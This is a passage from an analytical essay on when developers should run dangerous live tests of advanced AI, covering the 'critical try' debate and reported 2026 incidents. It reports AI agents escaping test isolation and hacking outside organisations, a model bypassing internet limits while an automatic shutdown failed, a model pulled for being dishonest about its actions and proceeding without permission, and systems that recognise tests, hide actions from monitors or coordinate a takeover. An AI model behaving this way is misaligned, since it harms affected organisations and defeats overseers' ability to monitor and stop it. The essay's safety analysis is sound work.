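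Better evidence can also make a disagreement about values irrelevant to the decision. If detection power in the base case rose from 0.95 to 0.961, the test would have positive value for the cautious owner too, so both owners would run it. They would still disagree about how much weight a catastrophe deserves, but raising detection power by about one percentage point may be easier than resolving that disagreement.

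## Does advanced AI allow only one try?

Better evidence can settle many disagreements about whether to run a live test, but Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that with advanced AI, nobody can safely collect the evidence that matters most. In his view, the only way to find out for certain whether an AI system that could kill everyone would do so is to run it. If he is right, the first such system is a critical try, an attempt whose failure would rule out any further attempt. Several of his critics accept this but disagree with him about how much people can learn beforehand and whether it will be enough.

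### The argument

Yudkowsky made the argument in a 2022 list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. He returned to it in *A Closer Look at Before and After*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Nate Soares, and in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026). It concerns alignment, the problem of giving an AI system the goals its makers intend, and goes roughly like this:

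- At some point people will build an AI system, or a group of them, that could kill everyone if it tried.
- If they have got its goals wrong, everyone dies and nobody can correct the mistake.
- Until then, every experiment that people can survive involves AI that could not kill everyone.
- People must therefore take what they learned from weaker systems and apply it to a powerful one, without having tried it there.

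The supplement calls the two periods Before and After. Suppose you are thinking of making your co-worker Bob the dictator of your country. You could first make him mock dictator of your town to see whether he abuses his power. But abusing mock power in front of townspeople who can still beat him up is very different from ordering the army to intimidate parliament. Bob could pass the mock test and still abuse real power later, even if he hasn't changed.

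Researchers could try to trick a weak AI system into believing it has a real chance to take over. The supplement answers that this tests only systems dumb enough to be fooled. Being told you have a weapon also differs from building one yourself and understanding how it works. Researchers could instead try to read a system's mind and predict what it would do with real power. This would rely on a theory of how minds change as they become more capable, which researchers could not have tested on the powerful system either.

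In the model, testing a mechanism by running the powerful system has a test hazard (q) close to 1 if a faulty system would certainly cause a catastrophe when given the chance. Such a test is no better than relying on the system untested. Experiments on weak systems have a q close to 0, so their value depends on their detection power (d).

Yudkowsky thinks the lessons from Before won't be good enough After, when people understand so little about what happens inside AI systems. He accepts that people can learn a lot from weaker systems, and he denies ever having wanted researchers to get everything right from pure theory. He also doesn't think the problem is impossible. He wrote in 2022 that with unlimited retries, people would find out within a hundred years which ideas worked. He didn't ask for certainty either. He would have accepted a powerful system that could stop others from building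 a deadly one, if its chance of killing more than a billion people was below 50 per cent. He thought the likely alternative was that everyone would die.

### Two lost spacecraft

Yudkowsky compares advanced AI to space probes, because engineers can't go and repair a probe after launch. The designers of the Viking 1 lander had planned for this by letting engineers change its software by radio, but the 1982 battery update misdirected the antenna, which cut off the only way to send a correction. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory sent commands for several months without success, according to the laboratory's *Attempts to Communicate to Viking Lander 1 Concluded*.

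(*Irretrievability* says that the antenna was no longer pointing at the orbiter. This seems to be a slip, since JPL's *Viking Orbiter 1 Mission Concluded* (1980) had announced the end of the orbiter's mission two years earlier, and Green, in *Viking 1 shuts down*, says that the lander was by then transmitting directly to Earth.)

Viking 1 is good evidence that the ability to correct errors doesn't protect against an error that destroys that ability. An AI developer who plans to retrain or shut down a faulty system is in a similar position, and the system might disable the means of correction on purpose. But one accident doesn't show how often such errors occur. According to NASA, the lander's primary mission ended in November 1976, six years before the accident.

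Mars Observer better illustrates how a test can leave out the conditions that matter, because a ground test would have missed the slow leak that probably destroyed the probe. *Irretrievability* says the probe exploded when it restarted its engine. JPL's *Potential Causes of the Loss of Mars Observer Identified* says contact ended earlier, while the probe was pressurising its fuel tanks, three days before the engine was due to fire. This difference doesn't affect Yudkowsky's argument.

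The case also gives some reason for hope, because engineers could have seen beforehand that they were using the propulsion system in a way its earlier record didn't cover, even if they could not have predicted the leak. The system came from a satellite built to orbit the Earth, and Drew Ex Machina's *First Pictures* (2023) notes that its designers never meant it to wait months before pressurisation. The original plan was to pressurise the tanks five days after launch, according to the American Institute of Physics. With AI, developers may find it harder to tell which change is the dangerous one.

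Even people who survive a critical failure may learn little from it. Nobody knows for certain what destroyed Mars Observer. The probe had switched off its transmitter to protect it from the shock of pressurisation, so it sent back no data about the failure. Official investigators settled on the leak by elimination, and Malin Space Science Systems' *The Loss of Mars Observer* (1995) lists other possible causes, including a short circuit and the failure of both transmitters.

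### What makes a try critical

In *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out that critical tries are everywhere. An act is a critical try if it rests on an assumption and you would die if that assumption were false. When you sip from a new bottle of water, you assume that nobody has poisoned it, and if you are wrong you won't live to learn from the mistake. This doesn't worry anyone because poison is so unlikely, which shows that a try can be critical and still be very unlikely to fail.

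People sometimes succeed at something difficult on the first try, as they did with the moon landing. Carlsmith says they generally do this by practising in conditions that are less dangerous but similar enough. He thinks the real worry about AI is that such practice won't teach people enough, which is separate from the claim that there will be a critical try.

He adds that success may not require any special skill. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a new AI system is only pretending to share its makers' goals. The usual training methods may never produce such systems, in which case any way of proceeding would have been safe. But the developer would still have been taking an unacceptable risk, given what anyone knew at the time.

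A reader of *Irretrievability* asked whether any extinction threat would not count as one-shot, giving the example of an asteroid heading for the earth. Another reader replied that an asteroid mostly sets a time limit. If a mission to deflect it fails with time left, people can send another. A try is critical when the try itself is likely to prevent later ones, as launching a hostile superintelligence would.

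In the same discussion, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project treated "first" and "critical" as separate properties. Astronauts who take off in a capsule identical to ten that have already flown safely are risking their lives, but the flight is hardly a first try. A developer can therefore make a try less of a first by running realistic tests beforehand, or less critical by adding monitoring and backup defences. In the model, realistic tests raise d and defences lower q.

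Kokotajlo also expects more than one such try, because each generation of AI will help to build the next. If each try had a one in three chance of failing, the chance of at least one failure in two independent tries would be 56 per cent. He puts the chance of failure under the developers' current plans at 80 or 90 per cent, largely because they are racing each other. The race depends on companies and governments, so a treaty could change it without any progress in alignment.

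### How much do people learn from weaker systems?

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano replied to Yudkowsky's list in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He agrees that people have to get alignment right on the first critical try, and thinks AI has a good chance of permanently disempowering humanity. But he objects that Yudkowsky often conflates this with the claim that nobody can learn anything about alignment from earlier experiments and failures. He argues that researchers can already study small models of alignment failures, and can work towards standards for understanding AI systems, which they don't yet meet.

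Christiano thinks the critical try makes things harder mainly for institutions. Engineers usually have to solve a problem before their product works, but AI developers will probably be able to sell valuable products without solving alignment. Their failures may therefore not force them to solve it until it is too late.

Sam Marks, then a graduate student in mathematics, made a similar complaint in a comment on Christiano's reply. In 2026 some readers of *Irretrievability* accused both men of answering a claim that Yudkowsky had never made. They said Yudkowsky was asking whether people would learn enough, and the critics had replied that people would learn something. One reader compared this to Alice asking whether they will sell enough paintings to cover the rent, and Bob replying that she is downplaying how revenue helps to pay it.

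Marks then argued that each level of AI capability carries some chance of an irrecoverable catastrophe, but that preparation with weaker systems can reduce it substantially. People can use those systems to study alignment, strengthen society's defences and do some of the research. How much this helps depends on how long people have with the weaker systems, how well they use the time, and how closely those systems resemble the stronger ones. Marks concluded that he and Yudkowsky disagree about how much such preparation helps, and that the essay had not changed his estimate. Another participant likewise objected that the essay's arguments could not establish how much carries over to stronger systems.

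The model shows why it is hard to agree on what counts as "enough". Suppose experiments on weak systems are harmless (q = 0), and ignore their running cost. A pass justifies relying on a mechanism only if the experiments miss a small enough share of faults. With B = 1 and L = 1,000, the largest acceptable share depends on how likely the mechanism was to work before the experiments.

| Chance that it works, before testing | Largest share of faults the tests can miss |
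|---|---|
| 99% | 1 in 10 |
| 90% | 1 in 111 |
| 50% | 1 in 1,000 |
| 10% | 1 in 9,000 |

Two people could agree exactly on how much experiments reveal and still disagree about whether to go ahead, because they started with different opinions of the mechanism. Christiano thinks people mostly don't know how hard alignment is. Yudkowsky is confident that it is very hard, so he would need far better tests before going ahead. A larger benefit can also make weaker tests acceptable. If advanced AI were worth 100 instead of 1, someone who gave the mechanism an even chance of working could accept tests that missed 1 fault in 10.

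Marks's kind of preparation can also improve the mechanism. If research on weak systems raised the chance that it works from 50 to 90 per cent, the tests could be nine times as likely to miss a fault and still meet the same standard. Reading the table only as a standard for inspection therefore understates the value of experiments.

Historical cases don't establish how likely a single try is to succeed, because one could argue for almost any chance of success by choosing the right cases. A former aerospace engineer who commented on the essay reported that about half of the cubesats (very small satellites, often university projects) launched up to 2009 never made contact or fell silent within days. The Soviet N-1 moon rocket blew up on all four of its flights, but the American moon landing succeeded. Yudkowsky's third example is the Maginot Line, the fortifications that Germany bypassed when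 it conquered France in 1940. France had no second try, but another commenter observed that the German attack was also a single try, and it worked.

Yudkowsky's better argument is that the step from harmless AI to AI that could kill everyone will be much larger than the step from a vacuum chamber to space. NASA's ground tests still missed something, even though NASA understood conditions in space far better than anyone understands the inside of an AI system. This is a good reason to expect poor results from testing, but we can't tell from it how poor they will be.

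Successive AI systems offer more direct evidence. Before training a stronger system, researchers could write down which safety methods they expect to keep working and which new faults they expect to find, then check their predictions later. Christiano suspects that if Yudkowsky had made such concrete predictions over the previous decade, many would have been wrong. If developers' predictions were consistently bad, that would support Yudkowsky's case, while consistently good predictions would weaken it without refuting it, since they would all come from Before.

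If Anyone Builds It gives an example of a good record that misleads. Aliens offer humanity great wealth for making a delivery to another star, and will destroy the Earth if the delivery fails. Scientists who knew only Newton's mechanics would have seen it make a great many successful predictions, but the theory breaks down near the speed of light. Their only warnings would be small anomalies, such as an unexplained drift in Mercury's orbit. The example is less discouraging if the scientists can first practise with a series of faster and faster flights. These would reveal the problem, because Newton's formula for momentum is wrong by about half a per cent at a tenth of the speed of light, and the error grows smoothly from there.

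### Does dangerous capability arrive gradually?

Christiano expects AI to develop in roughly this way, with developers continuing to train their systems as they become more capable, so he sees no reason why alignment should have to survive one drastic jump in capability. He also doubts that a system could conceal its abilities until they were overwhelming. Training rewards impressive performance, so before anyone built a system with some extraordinary ability, other systems would have done things only slightly less impressive.

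Gradual progress would also give people time to use AI for alignment research. Christiano thinks AI will be able to speed up this research considerably before it becomes catastrophically dangerous, though he grants that it is fair to ask why AI would solve alignment if humans can't. One sympathetic reader was surprised that *Irretrievability* doesn't discuss this hope, and suggested objections a pessimist might make: making AI more capable may be easier to automate than making it safe, a system able to solve alignment might already need to be aligned, and developers might pass the point of no return before the useful results arrived.

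Small steps help only if each one reveals something about the next. A commenter gave the example of someone who fears that a bomb of a certain size will ignite the atmosphere. Exploding bombs a tenth and then two tenths of that size would not help, because they would give no warning before the air caught fire. The SPERT reactor tests were a milder case, in which the smaller surges gave no sign of the pressure that destroyed the core.

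The steps must also come slowly enough for people to react. Yudkowsky points out that German battalions came through the Ardennes forest one after another, but France had no time to rebuild its defences between them. Another commenter drew on control theory, the study of how to keep a system on course, to argue that people must be able to notice and correct errors faster than the system goes wrong. Viking 1's controllers lost their means of correction all at once, while Mars Observer's controllers could have had months to act but didn't detect the leak. Christiano expects AI to go from having a large impact to transforming the world in years, and possibly in months. Even if he is right that progress is gradual, people may not have enough time.

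Researchers can look for sudden changes by comparing successive systems. They can also compare how long it takes to find and repair a fault with how long it takes to build the next system. One large surprise would be strong evidence against the view that progress is gradual, but a smooth record can't rule out a surprise later. If ten generations passed without a surprise, and each had the same independent chance of one, that chance could still be as high as 26 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level used in the rule of three.

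### Would a faulty system hide its faults?

Kokotajlo asks readers to imagine a spacecraft that, unlike a real one, behaves differently because it is being tested. Its software contains a variable that is always 1 during tests and becomes 0 only when live astronauts are on board. The variable affects many other calculations, and nobody can understand the code. An AI system that recognises tests would have much the same defect. In the base case, even a small rate of recognition makes passing a test worthless as evidence of safety.

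Yudkowsky expects deception to hide other problems too. In his 2022 list he guessed that about half of superintelligence's alignment problems would first appear after systems had begun to fake good behaviour. Researchers would have to foresee those problems, produce them early in the laboratory, and find solutions that still worked later. Christiano answers that researchers can study deception itself in advance. He argues that solving it would let them study whatever it was hiding, and that if they failed to solve it, everyone would die anyway. Marks adds that systems may try to deceive people before they are good at it, which would give researchers some chances to learn.

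These replies are persuasive if the early attempts are clumsy and researchers respond by finding the cause, but less so if researchers train away whatever they notice, since that could leave only the attempts they can't notice. Developers had some failures to learn from in 2026, when AI systems under test broke into other organisations' computers, but they can learn little from the failures they discover about the ones they miss.

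Researchers could measure this by deliberately planting faults in AI systems, asking a separate team to find them, and counting how many it finds. This would give an estimate of d for hidden faults. The estimate would be most useful if the test systems had good reason to hide the faults and were at least as good at hiding them as the systems developers wanted to use. *If Anyone Builds It* would object that a planted fault in a weak system still differs from a natural one in a system with real power, and no experiment of this kind can remove that difference entirely.

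Methods for reading what happens inside AI systems could also help, because they might reveal a fault before the system acted on it. One participant in the 2026 discussion placed much of their remaining hope in such methods because they could turn a critical failure into an ordinary one. Another replied that a company that caught its system misbehaving would carry on anyway, for fear that competitors would overtake it. If so, better detection would help no more than the Ignalina experiments, which revealed a fault in the shutdown rods that was not corrected before the Chernobyl accident.

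### Need any AI system hold decisive power?

The argument so far assumes that some AI system will eventually be able to take over. Researchers call this ability a decisive strategic advantage, and Carlsmith distinguishes four kinds.

| Kind of advantage | What it means | How people might avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Unilateral | One AI agent could take over without help from other agents | Keep the rest of the world strong enough to resist any single agent |
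| Coordination | A group of agents could take over together, and could coordinate to do so | Depend less on AI agents for protection, and keep them from coordinating |
| Short-term correlation | Humans would lose control if a set of agents all sought power within a short time, even separately | Harder, because agents don't need to coordinate |
| Long-term correlation | The same would happen if they did so over a long time | Notice and correct each attempt before the next |

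Carlsmith thinks people may be able to avoid a unilateral advantage and should try to. But he worries about how they would restrain a very capable agent. Stopping a superintelligent hacker, for example, may take superintelligent defenders, which could join the attacker. Defences that don't involve AI agents would help. So would cutting off the private channels agents could use to make plans, though he thinks this will be difficult with highly superintelligent ones.

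Agents might also seek power around the same time without planning it together. A war or natural disaster could give many of them an opportunity at once, or one agent's visible attempt could prompt others to join in. If the attempts came six months apart, people would have more time to deal with each one.

Yudkowsky argues that having AI systems police each other is itself a critical try, because if the scheme fails, everyone is dead and nobody can design a better one. He also expects superintelligent systems to make agreements with each other that exclude humans. Carlsmith's analysis partly supports him, because preventing any one AI from being able to take over alone may create a situation in which a group could take over together. Still, every agent in the group would then have to choose takeover, which may be less likely than a single agent choosing it. How much less likely depends on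 how similar the agents are, since copies of one model, or models with the same training, might all have the same fault.

A commenter on Carlsmith's essay suggested that people could also lose control without any AI system having a decisive advantage. They might start using AI in ways that gradually reduce human control and then be unwilling to stop. Preventing all four kinds of advantage would not rule this out.

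No human today could take over the world without the cooperation of others, but that is only weak evidence about AI agents, which may be able to copy and improve themselves. More relevant evidence would come from checking whether a new system can defeat existing defences, whether agents can communicate unnoticed, and how many essential services would fail if people switched off all AI agents at once. Governments and companies can make a decisive advantage less likely by keeping defences independent of AI agents, but they cannot make a misleading experiment informative.

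Carlsmith also notes that a takeover attempt may have any chance of success between 0 and 1, so there may be no single moment when a system gains a decisive advantage. Test hazard would then rise with each generation. A q slightly above 0.05 rules out a live test in the base case, so a developer should stop running such tests long before a faulty system would be likely to succeed at a takeover.

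## How have AI developers decided on dangerous tests, and who should decide?

In 2026, several AI developers discovered that AI systems had got out of tests or training runs and into other people's computers. The developers mostly decided for themselves what to pause and when to resume, although a worse failure would have hurt many people outside the companies.

### The incidents of 2026

In July, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was testing how well several of its AI systems could break into computers. It had reduced their safeguards for these tests and relied on isolating them from the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the systems got around the isolation, compromised parts of OpenAI's own research network and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI software and data for other developers. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI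 training for two weeks* (2026) adds that they also hacked four other services, which it does not name.

OpenAI asked two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to study the attack. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (METR, 2026) reported that about 1,200 agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) had been in contact with each other, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) reported that OpenAI had failed to act on earlier evidence that its systems were breaking out of their test environments.

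Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reviewed its own cybersecurity tests the same month. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, 2026) reported that three Claude models had broken into three real organisations in tests going back to April, and that harmful code from one of the models had run on 15 computer systems. Anthropic had set up the tests wrongly, so tests meant to be harmless were live. It later halted its external cybersecurity tests and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, also reported a case in July, which involved 122 runs.

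On 20 September an OpenAI system got limited access to the internet during training. It had been asked to identify a person from clues, and it used the access to question a public chatbot. The harm seems to have been slight, but the response was worrying. Monitoring software flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and someone began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. The run should then have stopped automatically, but it didn't. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) says that this caused confusion about whether the run should have been stopped. Staff stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after the reviewer acknowledged the alert.

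This was a real failure of an automatic shutdown for an AI system, discovered during a run that was not meant to test the shutdown. The emergency shutdown at Chernobyl failed in similar circumstances.

Nobody can use these figures to rank the developers by failure rate, because METR counted agents, Anthropic counted organisations and infected systems, and the UK figure is a number of runs. A test that asks a system to break into computers also gives it more chances to do harm than a search task does, especially with reduced safeguards. The totals also depend on how hard each developer looked. In August, reports about OpenAI mentioned five outside victims. By late October, after a broad review of past activity, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*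 (2026). A developer that had never done such a review would have a shorter list but might be no safer.

### What the incidents show about the test hazard

All these harms were recoverable, at least in the sense that the companies could investigate, warn the people affected and change their safeguards. In each incident, therefore, a mechanism was faulty and no catastrophe followed, which is some evidence that the test hazard, q, was not close to 1 for these systems.

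The absence of a catastrophe is weak evidence that q was low. By the reasoning behind the rule of three, five independent failures without a catastrophe would still allow a q of up to 0.45. In the base case, a test stops being worthwhile once q exceeds about 0.051, and it would take about 58 such failures to show that q was below that. The 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face can't count as 700 independent failures, because they were working together. Nor can the 100 organisations count as 100, since many of the incidents may have had the same cause. The record also couldn't include a failure that killed everyone, because nobody would be left to add it.

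The record also comes from systems with fairly limited goals. METR thought the agents in July were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. Their success in breaking into other companies' computers suggests that a more capable system with a more ambitious goal could do much more damage, but it doesn't show how likely such a system is.

The incidents are more informative about p, the chance that the mechanism works. The base case sets p at 99 per cent, and anyone who was that confident in the isolation of these tests should now be less confident. This matters because the base-case test loses 0.201 if the chance of a fault is 2 per cent instead of 1 per cent.

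Better monitoring may lower q by giving people time to step in. When OpenAI replayed the records of the July attack through its new monitoring system, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. But this was a test on a failure OpenAI already knew about. An alert can also prevent a catastrophe only if someone or something then stops the system in time. In September the alert was just as prompt, but the run still went on for hours.

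### How the developers decided to resume

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how a system for very long tasks failed in ways the company's usual tests had not covered. OpenAI suspended its own staff's access, built new tests from the failures, added monitoring and then restored limited access. It published this account on 20 July as an example of the value of releasing systems step by step. The next day, it disclosed the July attack on Hugging Face (OpenAI, 2026).

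In August OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest systems it meant to release. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) says that OpenAI used the time to strengthen the isolation of its research network and to attack its own safeguards in search of weaknesses (red-teaming). It also assessed suspended work piece by piece before allowing it to continue. In a form of staged testing, it kept its largest planned run on hold while smaller runs provided evidence about how the systems behaved. The new monitoring added an estimated 20 per cent to the computing power needed for the activity it covered.

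OpenAI restarted the largest run on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Just over three weeks later, the September run got onto the internet through a gap that the August work had not closed.

After that incident, OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable systems and using them for any work that involved tools. It said it would resume after confirming that the gap was closed and doing more red-teaming. In the red-teaming, teams of AI agents tried to break out of the research network and found several previously unknown weaknesses, some of which let them reach the live internet. OpenAI repaired these and resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. It did not resume the run in which the escape happened, even though the training had already been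 penalising that behaviour correctly.

The red-teaming was a live test, because it gave capable systems a real chance to escape, and some of them did. It also helped people outside OpenAI, since the agents found a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression program. OpenAI could repair each fault the agents found, but a system with that many hidden faults may well contain others. OpenAI said only that it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, so routes that are harder to exploit may remain.

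On 22 October two outside groups, METR and Redwood, reported further weaknesses from a trial review earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had since repaired every weakness that affected its working safeguards, but neither group had checked the repairs.

Developers have also acted before anything went badly wrong outside their companies. In late September OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had done worse than its predecessor in internal tests. The commentator thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes the company's head of safety systems as saying that the system was less honest about what it had done and went ahead with tasks without asking permission. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) required a safety review before a system moved from research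 to internal use, and another before release. It also described training the company's most advanced systems without live internet access as the responsible approach.

On 30 November, Anthropic postponed the first stage of training for its next system from November to January. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no particular incident had prompted the delay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The company wanted better security and alignment, and would wait longer if it was not satisfied by January. This is closer to the case for waiting than OpenAI's pauses were, because Anthropic chose to learn more before taking the risk, though it will also decide for itself whether it has learned enough.

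### A safety case before training

On 28 September, three days before it resumed training, OpenAI proposed a more formal way of making these decisions. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says that developers should have to produce structured safety documents, ideally safety cases, before continuing any reinforcement learning run on their most advanced systems. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Other dangerous industries have long used safety cases, and OpenAI wants to apply them earlier, before the system is finished.

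The argument would have to cover training, isolation and monitoring. Developers should record whether a system recognises that it is being tested, and set a level at which this would block the run. 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, describes the review that follows:

- Someone else on the staff writes a dissenting report, looking for holes in the argument and giving an independent estimate of the risk. The training team has to answer it.
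- Senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, then review the case. Each of them can veto the run.
- If nobody responds to an urgent alert in time, the run pauses automatically.
- If a new problem could make the safety case invalid, the company activates a plan to pause every run that depends on it.

The dissenting report is probably the most useful of these, because a safety case depends on its assumptions and the people who wrote it may not notice the weak ones. The safety case for the run of 20 September assumed that the system could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The monitoring worked, but the first assumption was false. Relying on the automatic shutdown would also have been a mistake. The safety section of the Chernobyl test programme was a formality, at least by the first Soviet account, and a company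 in a hurry could easily treat a safety case the same way.

The rules are also limited to reinforcement learning and do not cover internal or public use, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. OpenAI calls safety cases an aspiration because each new level of capability can bring behaviour that nobody expected. Engineers who write a safety case for an aircraft have a much better idea of how it will behave.

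A safety case can still make the decision easier to criticise. In a good one, the developer would give figures for the numerical model's chance of a fault, test hazard and detection power, and explain where each comes from and what would change it. A reviewer who thinks the developer has underestimated q can then discuss the evidence for it with them.

### When the loss falls on others

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees their decision. These people may be careful and well informed, but they are deciding about a loss that would fall mostly on others.

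In the numerical model with q = 0.10, running the test and relying on the mechanism after a pass has an expected value of −0.461 when the loss is 1,000. Suppose the developer would receive the whole benefit of 1 but suffer only 10 of the loss, perhaps because it can't lose more than the company is worth. The same test is then worth about 0.97 to the developer, so the developer would run a test that is bad for the world even if it had the probabilities right.

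Good intentions would not completely solve the problem. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider groups whose members all want what is best for everyone, but where any one of them can act alone. Suppose five developers are considering the same dangerous test, and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that at least one of them runs it is

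1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.41

If five developers each independently have a 90 per cent chance of correctly rejecting a test, there is still a 41 per cent chance that at least one of them will run it. With ten developers, the chance is 65 per cent. The most optimistic developer effectively makes the decision, and is also the one most likely to have made a mistake.

If the five developers use the same evidence and methods, their mistakes will overlap and the risk will be closer to 10 per cent. This weakens the curse, but it also makes their agreement less reassuring, because all five could be making the same mistake.

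Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg propose several remedies. The simplest is to talk to the others and share information before acting. Another is to take account of what the others have decided. Suppose a test had an even chance of being dangerous, and each developer judges such questions correctly 90 per cent of the time. A developer that thinks the test safe should put the danger at 10 per cent. If it then learns that the other four independently judged the test dangerous, it should put the danger at over 99 per cent. (The others may have held back for some other reason, such as cost, in which case their inaction means much less.)

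They also suggest deferring to the group, for example by accepting a majority vote or an institution's decision. With five independent votes, a majority would wrongly approve the dangerous test less than 1 per cent of the time.

Requiring every developer to agree creates the opposite problem. If each of five developers has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging a good test dangerous, there is a 41 per cent chance that at least one of them will veto it. That is the same as the chance of a bad test going ahead when any one developer can decide to run it. A majority vote would wrongly reject a good test less than 1 per cent of the time, so it is better than either rule when the votes are independent and the two kinds of mistake are about equally bad.

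OpenAI's proposed review has a milder version of this problem. If three senior leaders can each veto a run, and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of being wrong, they would approve a bad run once in 1,000 times but block a good one 27 per cent of the time. Blocking that many good runs may be acceptable, because the training team can improve the safety case and apply again, whereas nobody can undo a catastrophe. However, the real chance of approving a bad run is probably much higher than 1 in 1,000, because the three leaders work for the same company and read the same documents.

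### "Our rivals will do it anyway"

A developer may agree that a test is dangerous and still argue that refusing to run it would only let someone less careful take its place. Amodei (2026) makes a related argument about AI development as a whole in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He favours slowing down, but says that stopping or pausing is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first.

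This argument can work in the numerical model, because shelving is worth 0 only if nothing bad happens in the meantime. If shelving is worth less than −0.461, even the test with q = 0.10 is better. A chance of only about 1 in 2,200 that a rival causes the catastrophe would make shelving that bad.

But the comparison is fair only if running the test would remove the danger from the rival. Suppose a rival is about to run a similar test with q = 0.10 and will rely on its mechanism after a pass. This exposes everyone to an expected loss of 1.45. If the rival will do so whatever happens, a second developer's test makes things worse by 0.461 without reducing the danger from the rival. To justify its test, the second developer would have to expect it to cut that danger by about a third.

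A careful developer that gets ahead might produce better safeguards and share them, or build systems that help defend against badly made ones. Amodei hopes that Anthropic's example will also push other companies towards better practices, which he calls a "Race to the Top". thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* objects that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence to do this, which encourages others to race as well. If so, going ahead could increase the danger from rivals, and the argument would count against the test.

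A developer might instead run the test to avoid falling behind. Suppose two developers can each run the test with q = 0.10. If one shelves its system while the other goes ahead, the one that shelves it loses business worth 1. A catastrophe hurts both equally. The table shows one developer's expected value, ignoring the tiny chance that both would cause the catastrophe.

| | The rival shelves | The rival tests |
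|---|---|---|
| Shelve | 0 | −2.450 |
| Test | −0.461 | −1.911 |

If a developer's rival is going to test, the developer does better by testing too. If both reason this way, each will be right that the other is dangerous, but both will end up with −1.911 when they could have had 0. With five developers, each would expect to lose about 6.3. Each could truthfully cite the danger from the other four, but that danger exists only because those four are making the same argument.

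However, if the rival shelves, shelving is better too, so each developer would gladly hold back if it could be sure that the other would. OpenAI seems to have lacked this assurance. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), it said that its pause had put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that it had to make such choices without knowing whether other companies had comparable standards. Reliable information about rivals may be enough to change a developer's decision here.

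If being the only developer to test brought an extra advantage of more than 0.461, testing would be the better choice for each developer, whatever its rival did. Information alone would then not be enough to stop both from testing, and only a rule with penalties would do so.

Developers have some room to hold back on their own, as OpenAI and Anthropic both did in 2026. According to Amodei, the leading American developers are usually only a few months apart, and their lead over Chinese developers seldom exceeds six to twelve months. A six-week delay would use up about 12 to 23 per cent of a six-to-twelve-month lead. The loss matters, but a company with that lead can't claim that waiting six weeks would hand the technology to an authoritarian state. That argument is stronger against a year-long pause.

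### Evaluators, laws and accords

Developers have invited outside evaluators, signed voluntary agreements and asked for legislation. These deal with different parts of the problem.

Outside evaluators can find mistakes that a developer has missed and tell its rivals and the public how careful it is. Their usefulness depends on what they are allowed to see and say. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine only the period from 7 to 13 July, although the warning signs had begun weeks earlier.

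In November OpenAI agreed to let in assessors from Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo is sending six people for four months to look for signs that AI systems could secretly work against their developers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but says they won't get the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence from its reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the removal affects its conclusions. Even with perfect access, an evaluator who can only publish a report can't stop a test that the developer is determined to run.

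Voluntary accords could assure each company that its rivals will hold back too. In September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors, but it has no legal force. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also planned to set up a shared standards body by early 2027. On the day Anthropic announced its delay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed common standards that would require a company to show that its safeguards were adequate before its systems passed an agreed level of capability.

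Companies would need to agree on how to measure that level. OpenAI suggested using a score for how well a system predicts text, together with other tests. InfoCom reports that its own chief scientist thinks such scores are hard to compare between companies, and that outsiders can't verify the ones OpenAI has published. If rivals can't check each other's figures, an accord gives them little assurance. An accord also doesn't bind developers that haven't signed it, and because of the unilateralist's curse, one of them can be enough to defeat its purpose.

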